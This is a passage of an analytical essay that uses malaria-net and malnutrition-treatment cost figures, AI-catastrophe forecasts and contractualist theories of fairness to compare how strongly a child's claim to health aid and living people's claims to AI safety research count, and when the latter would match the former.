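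His objection is strong against the claim that later years have no value, since the patients clearly valued theirs. But they were comparing a longer life with a healthier one, so we can't tell from their answers how a year at 85 compares with a year at 35. The 70-year-old's six years come from a life table that assumes ordinary old age, so the prospect of rejuvenation would matter only if AI actually delivered it.

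The objection also does not weaken the fair innings argument, as Bostrom partly acknowledges by distinguishing the two views. A person can value every extra year and still have a weaker claim to it than someone who would otherwise die young. MacLean (2024), in *Longevity*, accepts that the desire to live does not diminish as people get more life, yet sees no justification for countries such as Britain to spend health care resources on lengthening the normal lifespan. The patients' answers show that their remaining years were worth a great deal to them, but not how those years rank against a child's, which is a question of fairness.

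### The three claims side by side

The table sets the child's claim to a net at 1 on every view and gives the two claims to AI safety relative to it. Bostrom's first three stances determine who is worse off but not how much extra weight that person should get, so their rows use the simplest rule, that halving the relevant number of years doubles the weight.

| How to measure the claim | 20-year-old | 70-year-old | 20-year-old's claim compared with years lost |
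|---|---|---|---|
| Years lost | 0.64 | 0.08 | – |
| Equal claims | 0.99 | 0.7 | 1.5 times |
| Fair innings of 70 years | 0.99 | 0 | 1.5 times |
| Williams's weights, ex ante | 0.64 | 0.07 | Unchanged |
| Williams's weights, ex post | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.4 times |
| Complete lives | Above 1 | Low | More than 1.5 times |
| Time-relative interests, child's connection at half strength | 1.3 | 0.16 | 2 times |
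| Remaining years | 0.83 | 0.4 | 1.3 times |
| Years already had | 0.06 | 0.002 | 0.1 times |
| Total years | 0.63 | 0.07 | Unchanged |
| Full cup | 0.58 | 0 | 0.9 times |

Leaving out the row for years already had, which the one-dose case gives us good reason to drop, the numerical estimates of the 20-year-old's claim range from about a quarter of the child's to 1.3 times the child's. This fivefold range is much narrower than the thirtyfold gap between the concerned and sceptical forecasters of AI catastrophe, so a donor who is unsure which theory of age is right should worry more about the forecast, at least for young adults. The choice of theory matters far more for the 70-year-old, whose claim ranges from nothing to about two-thirds of the child's.

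Public opinion is unlikely to settle which row is right. Oliver asked fifty people, mostly postgraduate students, to choose between pairs of patients with different lifetimes of health, and the rule that best fitted their answers varied with the kind of choice.

The 2-year-old may have a stronger claim to AI safety than the 20-year-old. She would be 12 when the catastrophe came, with about 64 years to lose, so measured by years lost, her claim to the research is 87% as strong as her claim to a net. On McMahan's account, it could be stronger than her claim to a net if what counts is her connection to her future on the day she would die. A 12-year-old has friends, memories and ambitions that a toddler lacks. If the toddler's connection is half as strong as an adult's and the 12-year-old's is nearly as strong as an adult's, the child's claim to AI safety is about 1.7 times as strong as her claim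 to a net.

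## How far malaria aid and AI safety work lower one person's risk

The comparison of the 2-year-old with the two adults assumed that a bed net and AI safety research would lower each person's chance of death by the same amount. The real amounts differ greatly. Researchers have tested nets in randomised trials, but nobody can run a trial to find out whether AI safety research prevents extinction.

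### What one net does for one child

Malaria killed an estimated 610,000 people in 2024, according to *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025), WHO's summary of its latest annual malaria report. About 95% of them died in WHO's African region, where 75% of the deaths were of children under five (UN News, 2025). That is about 435,000 children, so a net's typical beneficiary is a baby or a toddler. A 2-year-old has 74 years left on the world life table, but would have between 60 and 70 at death rates like Niger's.

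Three numbers determine how far a net lowers a child's risk of death:

risk reduction = yearly chance of dying of malaria without a net × share of those deaths the net prevents × years the net works

GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, gives figures for Nigeria in *Against Malaria Foundation*. Without nets, malaria would kill 0.68% of children under five each year. Nets prevent 55% of those deaths and protect a child for 1.2 years. Multiplying these figures gives a reduction in a child's risk of death of 0.45 percentage points, or 45 basis points, so nets save about one child for every 220 they protect.

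The death rate is the least certain of the three. GiveWell's 25th to 75th percentile range for it is 0.34% to 1.02%, which alone would put the risk reduction anywhere from 0.22 to 0.67 points. The rate also depends partly on an assumption in GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) that for every death attributed to malaria, malaria helps cause another 0.75 deaths that the statistics list under other causes. GiveWell assumes this because malaria programmes often save more children than the malaria deaths alone could account for. The Ugandan example there gives a risk reduction of 0.65 points, which would be 0.37 without this assumption.

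The evidence that nets work is much better. GiveWell relies mainly on a Cochrane review of 23 randomised trials, which found that handing out nets cuts malaria cases by 45%. Mosquitoes have since become more resistant to the usual insecticide, so GiveWell lowers its estimate by 5% to 30%, depending on the place and the type of net.

Children in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) have some of the strongest claims to a net. In *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC*, GiveWell estimates that they have a 0.88% chance of dying of malaria each year without nets, and that a year of effective protection cuts this risk by 24% to 56%, depending on the area, or 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points. GiveWell also compared nearby DRC households on opposite sides of a province border, where only one side had recently received nets, and found that net campaigns reduced both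 malaria infections and child deaths. It has hired an independent researcher to repeat this analysis but has not yet submitted the analysis for peer review.

A bed net's protection wears off as the net tears. In the months after a campaign in the DRC, more than 80% of children under one slept under a net. Two years later about half did, and in GiveWell's model the share falls to 20% after three years. A claim to a net is therefore a claim to a year or two of protection, after which the child needs a new net.

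### From the cost of averting a death to one child's risk

Donors more often see the cost of averting one death. Converting it into a risk reduction takes one division:

risk reduction = cost of protecting one more child ÷ cost of averting one child's death

In the Nigerian example it costs $20.20 to reach a child under five, but 22% of the children reached would have slept under a net anyway, so protecting one more child costs $25.90. GiveWell estimates that averting a death in this age group costs $5,875. Dividing $25.90 by $5,875 gives 0.44%, the same as before apart from rounding.

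Both costs have to refer to the same people. GiveWell's headline figure for Nigeria, about $4,300 per life saved, is lower partly because it also counts deaths prevented among older children and adults. Using it here would overstate the child's claim by more than a third.

Using the price of a net leads to the opposite mistake, because most people who sleep under nets are not small children. In the Ugandan example, people use 63% of the nets, 1.8 people sleep under each net in use, and 17% of those people are under five, so it takes about five nets to protect one small child. GiveWell expects its DRC grant to put 46 million additional nets into homes and avert about 67,000 deaths, or one death averted for every 690 nets. Each net therefore has about a 0.15% chance of saving someone, and the benefit to a small child who sleeps under one is considerably larger.

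If it costs about $5,000 to avert a death, each dollar spent on a child lowers her risk of death by about 1 in 5,000, whatever the dollar buys. Her claim to health aid is therefore stronger the more a programme can usefully spend on her. Keeping a Nigerian child under working nets until her fifth birthday would cost about $108 and lower her risk by about 1.9 percentage points, four times the reduction from a single net campaign.

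### Seasonal medicine and the malnourished child

Where malaria comes mostly in one season, health workers can give every child aged 3 to 59 months a monthly course of antimalarial drugs for four or five months. The WHO reports that these campaigns reached 54 million children in 2024, up from about 0.2 million in 2012. GiveWell's *Malaria Consortium* (2025) estimates that in parts of Chad malaria kills 0.48% of untreated children a year, that 70% of those deaths occur in the season, and that the drugs prevent 79% of them. Together, these figures imply that the drugs lower a child's risk of death by 0.27 percentage points, at a cost of $8. The reduction is 0.21 points for Karamoja in Uganda, based on figures in GiveWell's *Malaria Consortium*, written for an earlier grant.

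These estimates may be too high, since GiveWell's *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* (2024) cites an observational study of large programmes that found smaller effects than the trials did. The malaria death rate in Chad is also largely guesswork. The two main international estimates differ by more than a factor of two, and GiveWell believes neither source has any direct data on what Chadian children die of.

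Treatment for severe acute malnutrition (being dangerously thin or swollen with fluid) goes to children in much greater danger. Health workers find them by measuring the upper arm, and treat most of them at home with a ready-made therapeutic food and a short course of antibiotics. GiveWell's *Taimaka* (2025) covers a charity that does this in Gombe state, Nigeria. GiveWell estimates that 4.3% of these children would die within a year without treatment and that treatment prevents 59% of those deaths. Treatment costs $105 per child and lowers her risk of death by 2.5 percentage points, so her claim is between five and six times as strong as that of a Nigerian child who gets a net.

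The evidence is much weaker, however. Researchers consider it unethical to leave malnourished children untreated for a trial, so GiveWell has to infer the risk of death without treatment from studies of the 1980s and 1990s. An influential analysis found that severely wasted children died at more than 11 times the rate of well-nourished ones. Roodman (2022) reanalysed the data for GiveWell and found that severely wasted children were roughly four to six times as likely to die within a year.

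GiveWell's model first gave a death rate of 13.2% in Gombe, at which treatment would lower the child's risk by 7.8 points. GiveWell cut the rate by two-thirds because the original figure implied more deaths among malnourished children than seemed possible. Its middle ranges are 3% to 8% for the death rate and 15% to 70% for the effect of treatment. If both are at the bottom of their range, the risk falls by only 0.45 points, the same amount by which a net lowers a Nigerian child's risk. Estimates for earlier grants also vary. GiveWell's *International Rescue Committee (IRC)* reports a 2021 estimate of three to five points, and GiveWell expected between 1 and 14 points from the medical charity ALIMA's work in Chad, Niger and Nigeria.

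How much a charity lowers a child's risk also depends on whether the child would be treated without it. In the Niger example in GiveWell's *Community-Based Management of Acute Malnutrition (CMAM)* (2024), an untreated child has a 5.9% chance of dying, and treatment cuts that by 45%, or 2.7 percentage points. But 65% of the children in the programme would have received government treatment without the charity. For these children, the charity's support makes treatment about 2% more effective, so their risk falls by about 0.1 percentage points.

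The table collects these estimates, and its last column multiplies each risk reduction by the 2-year-old's 74 years. This probably overstates the benefit to the malnourished children, because some of them relapse.

| Aid to one child | Cost | Risk without it | Share removed | Risk reduction | Expected gain in life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net, Nigeria | $26 | 0.82% over 1.2 years | 55% | 0.45 points | 4 months |
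| Seasonal medicine, Chad | $8 | 0.34% in one season | 79% | 0.27 points | 10 weeks |
| Seasonal medicine, Uganda | $8 | 0.33% in one season | 64% | 0.21 points | 8 weeks |
| Malnutrition treatment, Nigeria | $105 | 4.3% in a year | 59% | 2.5 points | 1.9 years |
| Malnutrition treatment, Niger, if nobody else would treat her | $67 | 5.9% in a year | 45% | 2.7 points | 2 years |

A donor who wants the most good per dollar should choose the Nigerian nets in this table, which GiveWell rates at about 15 times the value of giving people cash. GiveWell rates Taimaka's malnutrition treatment at about 9 times, slightly below the level at which it normally made grants. A donor who wants to meet the strongest single claim should still choose Taimaka, because that claim belongs to the malnourished child.

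Rethink Priorities argues that contractualism most clearly supports charities of the kind GiveWell recommends, but which claim is strongest depends on how much a donor can know about a particular child. Children get nets because of where they live, while a malnourished child gets treatment because someone has measured her arm and found her in danger. Better diagnosis can make a claim stronger still. If a clinic knew that a drug would cut the risk of death for a child with severe malaria from 20% to 5% (invented figures), her claim would be over thirty times as strong as the average net recipient's. But a donor can rarely fund that treatment alone, because the money usually pays for a clinic that also treats mild cases.

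### What the aid cuts have changed

Money for malaria was short even before the recent cuts. According to the WHO, the world spent $3.9 billion on it in 2024, against a target of $9.3 billion for 2025. The US government abruptly stopped paying for much of this work in 2025, and The Global Fund's *Results Report 2026* (2026) calls that year's cuts in international financing far-reaching. The Global Fund, the largest funder of malaria programmes, has since cut its country allocations for 2026 to 2028 by an average of 18%. allAfrica's *Southern Africa*, written by the head of a South African malaria laboratory, reports that countries have scaled back nets, surveys and preventive drugs, and that cases have risen in Mozambique, Nigeria and Uganda. Floods in early 2026 also drove up cases in Mozambique, so the cuts explain only part of the rise there.

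Some of the damage from the US funding freeze was temporary. The US had frozen its funding by April 2025, and GiveWell's *Short-Term SMC Campaign Gaps* describes about $3.2 million in emergency support for seasonal malaria medicine campaigns in six countries. By the time the campaigns were due to start, US money had resumed in all of them except Cameroon.

Malaria has declined in some places. *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (allAfrica, 2026), a release from the charity Malaria Consortium, reports that malaria deaths in Burkina Faso fell by 44% between 2024 and 2025, from around 3,500 to just under 2,000. It says deaths among children under five fell by almost 60%, but its figures, from over 2,200 to around 1,300, give a fall of about 41%. These counts cover only reported deaths, and the WHO warns that aid cuts have weakened the surveillance they depend on.

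The cuts make a child less likely to get a net from someone else, so a donor's net helps her more. In GiveWell's Nigerian example, which predates the cuts, a randomly chosen child has a 22% chance of sleeping under a net anyway, so a donor's net lowers her risk by 0.35 percentage points on average. If no one else supplied nets, it would lower her risk by 0.45 points, so her claim can grow by at most 28% in this way.

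The other effect, a higher death rate among infected children, could be larger. If clinics close or run out of drugs, more of these children die, and doubling their death rate would double every child's claim to a net. Early guidance from the Global Fund suggested that it might put treatment ahead of prevention, which would limit the rise in the death rate but leave more children without nets.

The cuts therefore mostly increase the number of children with a strong claim, without making the strongest claims much stronger. Coefficient Giving (2026), a grant-maker that provided $212 million of the DRC grant, reports that without the grant, 10 of the country's 26 provinces would have had no money for the 2027 to 2029 net campaigns. It has also raised its 2026 budget for GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, but calls this a "one-off surge", so the gap may reopen.

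### What AI safety money buys

No one has comparable figures for AI safety. The conventional basis point is a round number that seems modest, but it isn't based on any measurement. It also has no fixed price, and a donor needs to know whether it costs $100 million or $100 billion.

One can at least work out what someone must believe to expect a given sum to lower the risk by one basis point. On the AI experts' median forecast of a 5% risk by 2100, one basis point is one five-hundredth of the total. An extra $1 billion would be expected to achieve this if it had a 4% chance of producing a safety method that nobody would otherwise have found in time, developers had a 50% chance of adopting that method, and the method would then prevent one catastrophe in ten. Multiplying these gives 0.2%, or one five-hundredth.

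Nobody has data for any of the three steps, and small errors in the estimates compound when multiplied. The billion would lower the risk by eight basis points if each estimate were twice as high, and by an eighth of a basis point if each were half as high.

The same beliefs imply a much smaller benefit for someone who thinks a catastrophe unlikely. If the risk is 0.12%, as the sceptical forecasters estimate, that billion would lower it by about a fortieth of a basis point. Lowering it by a full basis point would mean removing a twelfth of the risk. Someone who keeps the reduction at one basis point while lowering the forecast is therefore assuming that the research removes a larger share of the risk.

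A donor who is unsure of the effect can average the possible values, as with the forecasts. If $1 billion is equally likely to lower the risk by a tenth of a basis point, one basis point or ten, the average is 3.7 basis points. The strength of the claim then depends on whether the probability of the most optimistic case is one in three or one in a hundred.

Some safety work could also raise the risk. A technique that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably also makes it easier to sell, which may speed up development. Researchers who train on safety grants may go on to build more powerful systems, and a weak test may reassure a company about a dangerous system. An estimate of the benefit has to subtract these effects. Suppose a programme has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by two basis points, a 20% chance of raising it by one, and otherwise does nothing. The average reduction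 is one basis point. If the programme were as likely to raise the risk by two points as to lower it by two, the average reduction would be zero, and living people would have no claim to it, however much research it produced.

Malaria aid has side effects too. Preventive drugs may encourage resistance, and a donor's nets may lead other funders to spend their money elsewhere. But GiveWell can roughly quantify these effects. In Nigeria, it cuts its estimate of the benefit by 15% to account for other funders' reactions. For AI safety work, even whether the effect is good or bad is partly a matter of judgment.

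### The same money at three scales

Extra money for nets mostly protects more children, while extra money for AI safety lowers everyone's risk further. The table below uses the Nigerian figures for nets and assumes that the first $1 billion of additional AI safety money lowers each person's risk by one basis point. In one AI column, the reduction grows in proportion to the money, and in the other, four times as much money only doubles it.

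| Extra money | Additional children under nets | Each child's risk reduction | AI: reduction in proportion | AI: diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 38,500 | 45 basis points | 0.001 basis points | 0.03 basis points |
| $1 billion | 38.5 million | 45 basis points | 1 basis point | 1 basis point |
| $20 billion | More than exist | 45 basis points or less | 20 basis points | 4.5 basis points |

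The AI columns show the fall in the probability of a catastrophe, which is somewhat larger than the fall in one person's own risk.

The donor would run out of children to protect with nets before spending $20 billion. At $25.90 per additional child, that sum would pay for nets for 770 million children, but the world has only 642 million children under five, and most of them don't live where malaria is common. The money could buy replacement nets for the same children over several years, which would strengthen each child's claim, but only until malaria no longer threatened her. The world spent $5.4 billion less on malaria in 2024 than the 2025 target, so $20 billion would fill a gap of that size for less than four years.

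Other health programmes would also run out of room for more funding. A billion dollars would pay for a season of preventive drugs for 125 million children, more than twice as many as received them in 2024. An estimated 14.3 million children had severe acute malnutrition in 2019, and treating that many once would cost about $1.5 billion at Taimaka's price.

A donor with a larger health aid budget therefore has to fund weaker claims too. A donor with $1 million can spend it all on malnourished children whom nobody else would treat, lowering each child's risk of death by 2.5 percentage points. A donor with $20 billion would soon have treated all those children and would move on to children in places with less malaria. GiveWell puts the death rate in Zambia at 0.26%, so a net that worked as well there as in Nigeria would lower a child's risk by about 0.17 points.

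AI safety work has a limit too, since no amount of money can lower a 0.12% chance of catastrophe by 20 basis points (0.2 percentage points). The field may also be unable to absorb $20 billion quickly, because organizations would mostly be competing for the same few experienced researchers. In that case, the estimate that assumes diminishing returns is more realistic.

That column probably overstates the effect of the $1 million grant, because it is calculated as if the grant were the first money the field had received. Early funders have already paid for the most promising projects. A small addition to existing funding should reduce the risk roughly in proportion to its size, or by about 1 in 10 million.

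If a thousand people each give $1 million to AI safety, together they lower everyone's risk by one basis point, but each gift accounts for only a thousandth of that. Each person's claim to a donor's money is therefore minute if she considers only her own gift, but a thousand times as strong if she considers what the thousand donors should do together. This difference doesn't arise with nets, which lower each child's risk by 45 basis points whoever pays.

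## The point at which the claim to AI safety equals the claim to health aid

A child's claim to health aid and a living person's claim to AI safety work are both amounts of expected life, so one can set them equal and solve for whichever input is unknown. Let *q* be the fall in a child's chance of death that the aid causes, and *e* the years she can expect to live if she survives. Her claim is worth q × e years. Let *p* be the probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone, and *r* the share of that probability that the safety work removes. A person now aged *a* has R(a, T) years at stake in a catastrophe T years away, so her claim to the work is worth r × p × R(a, T) years. The two claims are equal when

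p = (q × e) / (r × R(a, T))

This is the crossing point. If the probability of catastrophe is higher than this, the claim to AI safety is the stronger one.

Suppose, in round numbers, that aid lowers a child's risk of death by 0.3 percentage points and she has 60 years ahead of her. The aid gives her an expected 0.18 years of life, or about 66 days. To give the same to someone who would lose 45 years in an AI catastrophe, safety work must cut the probability of catastrophe by 0.4 percentage points. If the work removes 10% of the risk, the risk must be at least 4%. If it removes 1%, the risk must be at least 40%. If it removes 0.1%, the risk would have to be 400%, which is impossible.

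### The required cut by age and date

AI safety work must do slightly more to match a bed net in Nigeria. A net lowers a small child's risk of death by 0.45 percentage points, and a 2-year-old has 74 years left on the world life table, so her claim is worth a third of a year of expected life. The table below shows by how many percentage points AI safety work must lower the probability of catastrophe to give people of different ages an equally strong claim.

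| Age now | Catastrophe in 2 years | In 10 years | In 25 years | In 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| 35 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 1.7 | 14 |
| 50 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 4.3 | Impossible |
| 65 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 30 | Impossible |

Under strict pairwise comparison, the relevant row is the one for a 5-year-old, because the youngest have the strongest claims. If the catastrophe is ten years away, AI safety work has to reduce the risk by 0.54 percentage points to match the claim to health aid. That is 54 times the one basis point that people conventionally assume.

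The next table gives the cut, in percentage points, for different starting risks and different shares removed.

| Probability of catastrophe | Work removes 0.1% of it | 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 5% | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 5 |
| 20% | 0.02 | 0.2 | 2 | 10 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.5 | 5 | 25 |

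If the work removes a tenth of the risk, a 5% risk is slightly too low for the 5-year-old's claim to AI safety to match the claim to health aid, but a 10% risk is high enough. With a 1% risk, the claim to AI safety falls slightly short even if the work removes half of the risk.

The child who would get the net is also in danger from AI. She has about 64 years at stake in a catastrophe ten years away, so once safety research removes 0.52 percentage points of risk, she gains more from it than from her own net. The donor who funds the research is then choosing what every child in the net programme would prefer, and everyone else gains too. Curran calls the principle that favours such choices, known as ex ante Pareto, "extremely plausible". The donor can therefore justify the choice to the parent of a child who later catches malaria, because the research improved that child's prospects more than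 a net would have.

This answer would not satisfy the parents of a malnourished child, because treating severe acute malnutrition lowers the child's risk of death by 2.5 percentage points, which is worth 1.85 years of life. To match that, AI safety work would have to remove three percentage points of a risk of death from AI ten years away. A donor who could fund the treatment should use this higher threshold.

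### Which input matters most

The inputs are all multiplied or divided, so doubling the risk, the share of it removed or the years at stake has the same effect as halving the benefit of the net. The input that matters most is therefore the one whose true value could differ from our best guess by the largest factor.

Moving the catastrophe from two years away to 25 years away raises the required cut by half for a young child's claim and fourteenfold for a 65-year-old's. GiveWell's uncertainty about malaria deaths changes the benefit of a net about threefold, and choosing malnutrition treatment instead of nets changes the health claim five- to sixfold. Estimates of the probability of catastrophe vary far more, from the sceptical forecasters' 0.12% to the concerned forecasters' 20%, a 167-fold difference.

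The share of the risk that AI safety work removes is even less certain. An estimate of it can easily be wrong by a factor of eight in either direction, and the work could increase the risk. Two people who both put the probability of catastrophe at 10% can reach opposite conclusions if one expects the work to remove a tenth of the risk and the other expects a thousandth, yet people argue mostly about the probability.

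### What current forecasts require

The next table applies the published forecasts to a 5-year-old. It adds up her expected loss up to each forecast's deadline, assuming that the probability of a catastrophe rises steadily between the dates forecasters gave and that a catastrophe kills everyone. It then shows what share of the risk AI safety work would have to remove, evenly across all dates, to match each kind of health aid.

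| Forecast | Life a 5-year-old can expect to lose | Share to remove to match a net | Share to remove to match malnutrition treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, 0.12% by 2100 | 16 days | Impossible | Impossible |
| Superforecasters, 2.4% by 2100 | 11 months | 37% | Impossible |
| AI experts, 5% by 2100 | 1.9 years | 17% | 96% |
| AI experts if progress is rapid, 10% by 2100 | 4.2 years | 8% | 44% |
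| Hubinger, 10% within a decade | 6.7 years | 5% | 28% |
| Concerned forecasters, 20% by 2100 | 7.2 years | 5% | 26% |

On the experts' median forecast, AI safety work would have to remove about a sixth of the risk to match one bed net, and nearly all of it to match malnutrition treatment. On the sceptics' forecast, it could match neither, because even eliminating the risk would add only 16 days to the child's life, compared with four months from a net.

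Hubinger's 10% and the concerned forecasters' 20% require almost the same share. His forecast is half as high, but the risk falls within ten years, when the child still has nearly her whole life to lose. This is the main way timing matters for the young, and it strengthens the claim to AI safety only if the work can take effect within those ten years.

The panel's forecasts also cover catastrophes that kill as little as a tenth of humanity. If these catastrophes killed a third of people on average, matching a net would require removing about half of the risk on the experts' forecast. On the superforecasters' forecast, even removing all of the risk would not be enough.

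### Why an early catastrophe helps and hurts the case

If the catastrophe would come early, everyone has more years of life at stake, but there is less time to prevent it. Suppose a funder spends the same amount every year, and each year's work lowers the risk by one basis point. The work gives a 5-year-old about five days of expected life if the catastrophe would come in two years, 22 days if it would come in ten, and about 42 days if it would come in 25 or 50. Her claim is strongest when the date is somewhere between 25 and 50 years away. A 65-year-old gets just over a day at two years, about three days at ten, and one day at 25, so an older person gains most when the date is about a decade away.

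Diminishing returns over time make the pattern less pronounced. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates the best level of spending for a 1% risk that arrives in 5, 10 or 20 years. That spending lowers the risk to 0.78% with five years to prepare, 0.67% with ten and 0.62% with twenty. Multiplied by a 5-year-old's years at stake, these cuts are worth about 53, 75 and 72 days. The second decade of preparation therefore adds nothing for her, because her years at stake fall enough to offset the further cut in risk.

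A high and early risk also weakens the claim to health aid, because a child saved from malaria may die in the catastrophe. If there is a 10% chance that everyone dies in ten years, the 2-year-old loses 10% of her 64 years at stake, and her remaining life expectancy falls from 74 years to about 68. With a 50% chance it falls to 42. Writing R_c for her own years at stake, the corrected crossing point is

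p = (q × e) / (r × R(a, T) + q × R_c)

The correction makes little difference when the work removes 10% of the risk, lowering the required probability from 5.4% to 5.2%. When the work removes 1%, the required probability falls from 54% to 37%. Work that removes only 0.1% now reaches the crossing point if the probability of catastrophe is 95%. Someone who is almost sure that everyone will die in ten years should think that a net buys a child little more than those ten years, so almost any reduction in the risk is worth more to her than the net. Few forecasters are nearly that sure, and the correction is negligible for a risk below about 10%.

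### The budget at which a funder crosses over

Extra money strengthens claims to AI safety but not a child's claim to a bed net, so at some budget the two claims are equal. If $1 billion removes one basis point of risk and the effect grows in proportion to spending, that budget is $54 billion for a catastrophe ten years away. If doubling the effect takes four times the money, it is about $2.9 trillion.

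Jones's assumptions about effectiveness are much less favourable. In his baseline case, money can remove at most half of the risk. Spending a full year's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year, removes half of that half, and spending a second year's GDP removes half of what is left. In a formula, with b the number of years' worth of GDP spent,

r = 0.5 × (1 − 0.5^b)

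US GDP is about $31 trillion. If the risk is 10%, the work has to remove 5.4% of it, which costs about two months of GDP, or $5.1 trillion. If the risk is 5%, the cost is $10.9 trillion. If it is 1%, no budget is large enough, because spending can remove only 0.5 percentage points and matching the child's claim takes 0.54. Jones chose the values behind these estimates as a starting point and did not measure them, so they are no better supported than the assumption of one basis point per billion. At a 5% risk, the budget needed to match the child's claim is about 200 times larger under Jones's values than under that assumption.

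Two other proposals give costs and effects that can be converted into a single child's claim. Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, imagines a project that costs $1 billion a year and removes 1% of an extinction risk of 1% per century. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, propose that the US government spend less than $400 billion over a decade to prevent nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. Up to $10 billion of that might go to AI safety and governance. They expect the package to lower the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points, and think 0.5 is a better estimate. Such a catastrophe might leave four in nine people alive, so each person's own risk of death falls by at least five-ninths of that reduction.

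The table compares a 5-year-old's claim to each programme with a Nigerian child's claim to a net. The catastrophe is ten years away in every case except Lewis's, which concerns the current year.

| Programme | Cost | Fall in each person's risk | Claim compared with a net |
|---|---|---|---|
| One donor, at one basis point per billion | $1 million | 0.001 basis points | 1/54,000 |
| Lewis's project, for one year | $1 billion | 0.013 basis points | 1/3,600 |
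| Shulman and Thornley's package, cautious estimate | $400 billion | 5.6 basis points | 0.1 |
| Shulman and Thornley's package, their better estimate | $400 billion | 28 basis points | 0.5 |
| Jones's best programme for a 1% risk | $49 trillion | 33 basis points | 0.6 |
| Jones's best programme for a 2% risk | $72 trillion | 80 basis points | 1.5 |

Jones's best programme for a 1% risk would use 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, and it still gives the child a weaker claim than a $26 net does. He reports twelve versions of his model with different inputs, and the best programme passes the crossing point in only two of them, one with a 2% risk and one in which money can remove 80% of the risk.

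A small donor is far from the point at which the two claims are equal. A $1 million grant to AI safety gives a 5-year-old about three minutes of expected life, compared with four months for each child who gets a net. Even if the catastrophe were certain and the grant removed the same tiny share of the risk, the child would gain only about an hour, while a net would still give a child 16 days, since she would have ten years to live. Under strict pairwise comparison, an individual donor should therefore fund health aid on any forecast, unless she thinks of herself as one of many donors who ought to act together.

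Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports Jones's view that the United States should spend at least 1% of its GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, on reducing AI risk. If each billion dollars reduced the risk by one basis point, this spending would exceed the crossing budget in about two months. With sharply diminishing returns, it would take more than nine years, nearly all the time available if the catastrophe is ten years away.

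A government also doesn't have to leave the malnourished child untreated. A funder with $60 billion could treat every child with severe acute malnutrition once, fill a year's gap in malaria funding, and still have $53 billion left. The strongest remaining claims would then be weaker, such as those of children in places with less malaria. For a child whose risk a net would lower by only 0.17 points, the required cut in AI risk is about 20 basis points, so the crossing budget drops to $20 billion. The two causes conflict most for funders who can afford only one.

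### When claims may be added together

Partial aggregation lowers the crossing point, because a claim to AI safety only has to be strong enough to count. Suppose a claim counts if it is at least a tenth as strong as the child's claim to a net. A 5-year-old's claim to AI safety then counts once the work removes 5.4 basis points of a risk ten years away, instead of 54. The threshold is 7 basis points for a 20-year-old, about 10 for a 35-year-old, and 37 for a 65-year-old.

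Around this cutoff, doubling the budget can reverse the result. At one basis point per billion, a $5 billion programme gives nobody a claim that counts, so nets are preferred. A $10 billion programme gives a relevant claim to everyone under about 35, more than half of the people alive. Those under 30 alone would gain about 200 million expected years of life, which outweighs the gain from spending the same amount on nets. That spending would give children at most about 130 million years, and only if there were 385 million unprotected children.

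The result then depends on where the cutoff lies, which the published cases barely narrow down. Rethink Priorities thinks that a 1% risk of death probably doesn't count against a 50% risk, and that a 49% risk could. So the cutoff may be anywhere between 2% and 98% of the strongest claim, which puts the required reduction in risk between about 1 and 53 basis points. A reduction of one basis point gives a 5-year-old a claim 1.8% as strong as a claim to a net, which is slightly weaker in relative terms than the claims of the strangers who lose to Amy. At the conventional estimate of what safety work achieves, partial aggregation therefore probably leads to the same conclusion as strict pairwise comparison.

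Tying the cutoff to the strongest claim also means that including one malnourished child in the health programme raises the required cut from 5.4 basis points to about 30, because her claim is between five and six times as strong as the others'. Oddly, the claims of billions of people to a $10 billion safety programme would then stop counting, even if she could get her $105 treatment from some other source. To avoid this, a partial aggregator would need to pay for her treatment first and then compare the remaining claims.

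Curran gives reasons against adding up claims to AI safety even when they are strong enough to pass such a cutoff. One is that nobody experiences the sum of many small improvements in people's prospects. But if this rules out adding the claims of people in danger from AI, it also rules out adding the claims of children who might get nets, since each of them gains a small improvement in her prospects too.

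Her ex post argument does separate the two. Children's malaria risks are largely independent, so a funder who spends $1 billion on nets can expect to save about 170,000 children and can justify the choice by pointing to those lives. The funder of a programme that cuts the AI risk by 54 basis points cannot do the same, because the programme has a 99.46% chance of saving no one. On this view, claims to AI safety do not add up as claims to nets do unless the programme is likely to save people. The sudden change in favour of AI safety is thus a feature of ex ante partial aggregation.

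Someone could try to avoid this by deciding which claims count before discounting them for probability. Death from AI is as bad as death from malaria, so all eight billion claims would count, however small the probability. Curran replies with the case of a new flight path that would save many passengers time but impose a tiny risk of a plane falling on a remote island's only inhabitant. Almost everyone would allow the route. But if we ignore probability when deciding which claims count, the passengers' convenience is irrelevant next to a death, and we must forbid it. Her reply is convincing because the same rule would forbid most ordinary activities.

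Philosophers have made similar arguments about future generations. In *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*, Heikkinen (2022) challenges the claim that plausible non-consequentialist theories are compatible with strong longtermism, the view that we ought to choose whatever makes the very distant future go best. The eight billion people now alive are a harder case for opponents of aggregation because they already exist.

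### Adding up every living person's years

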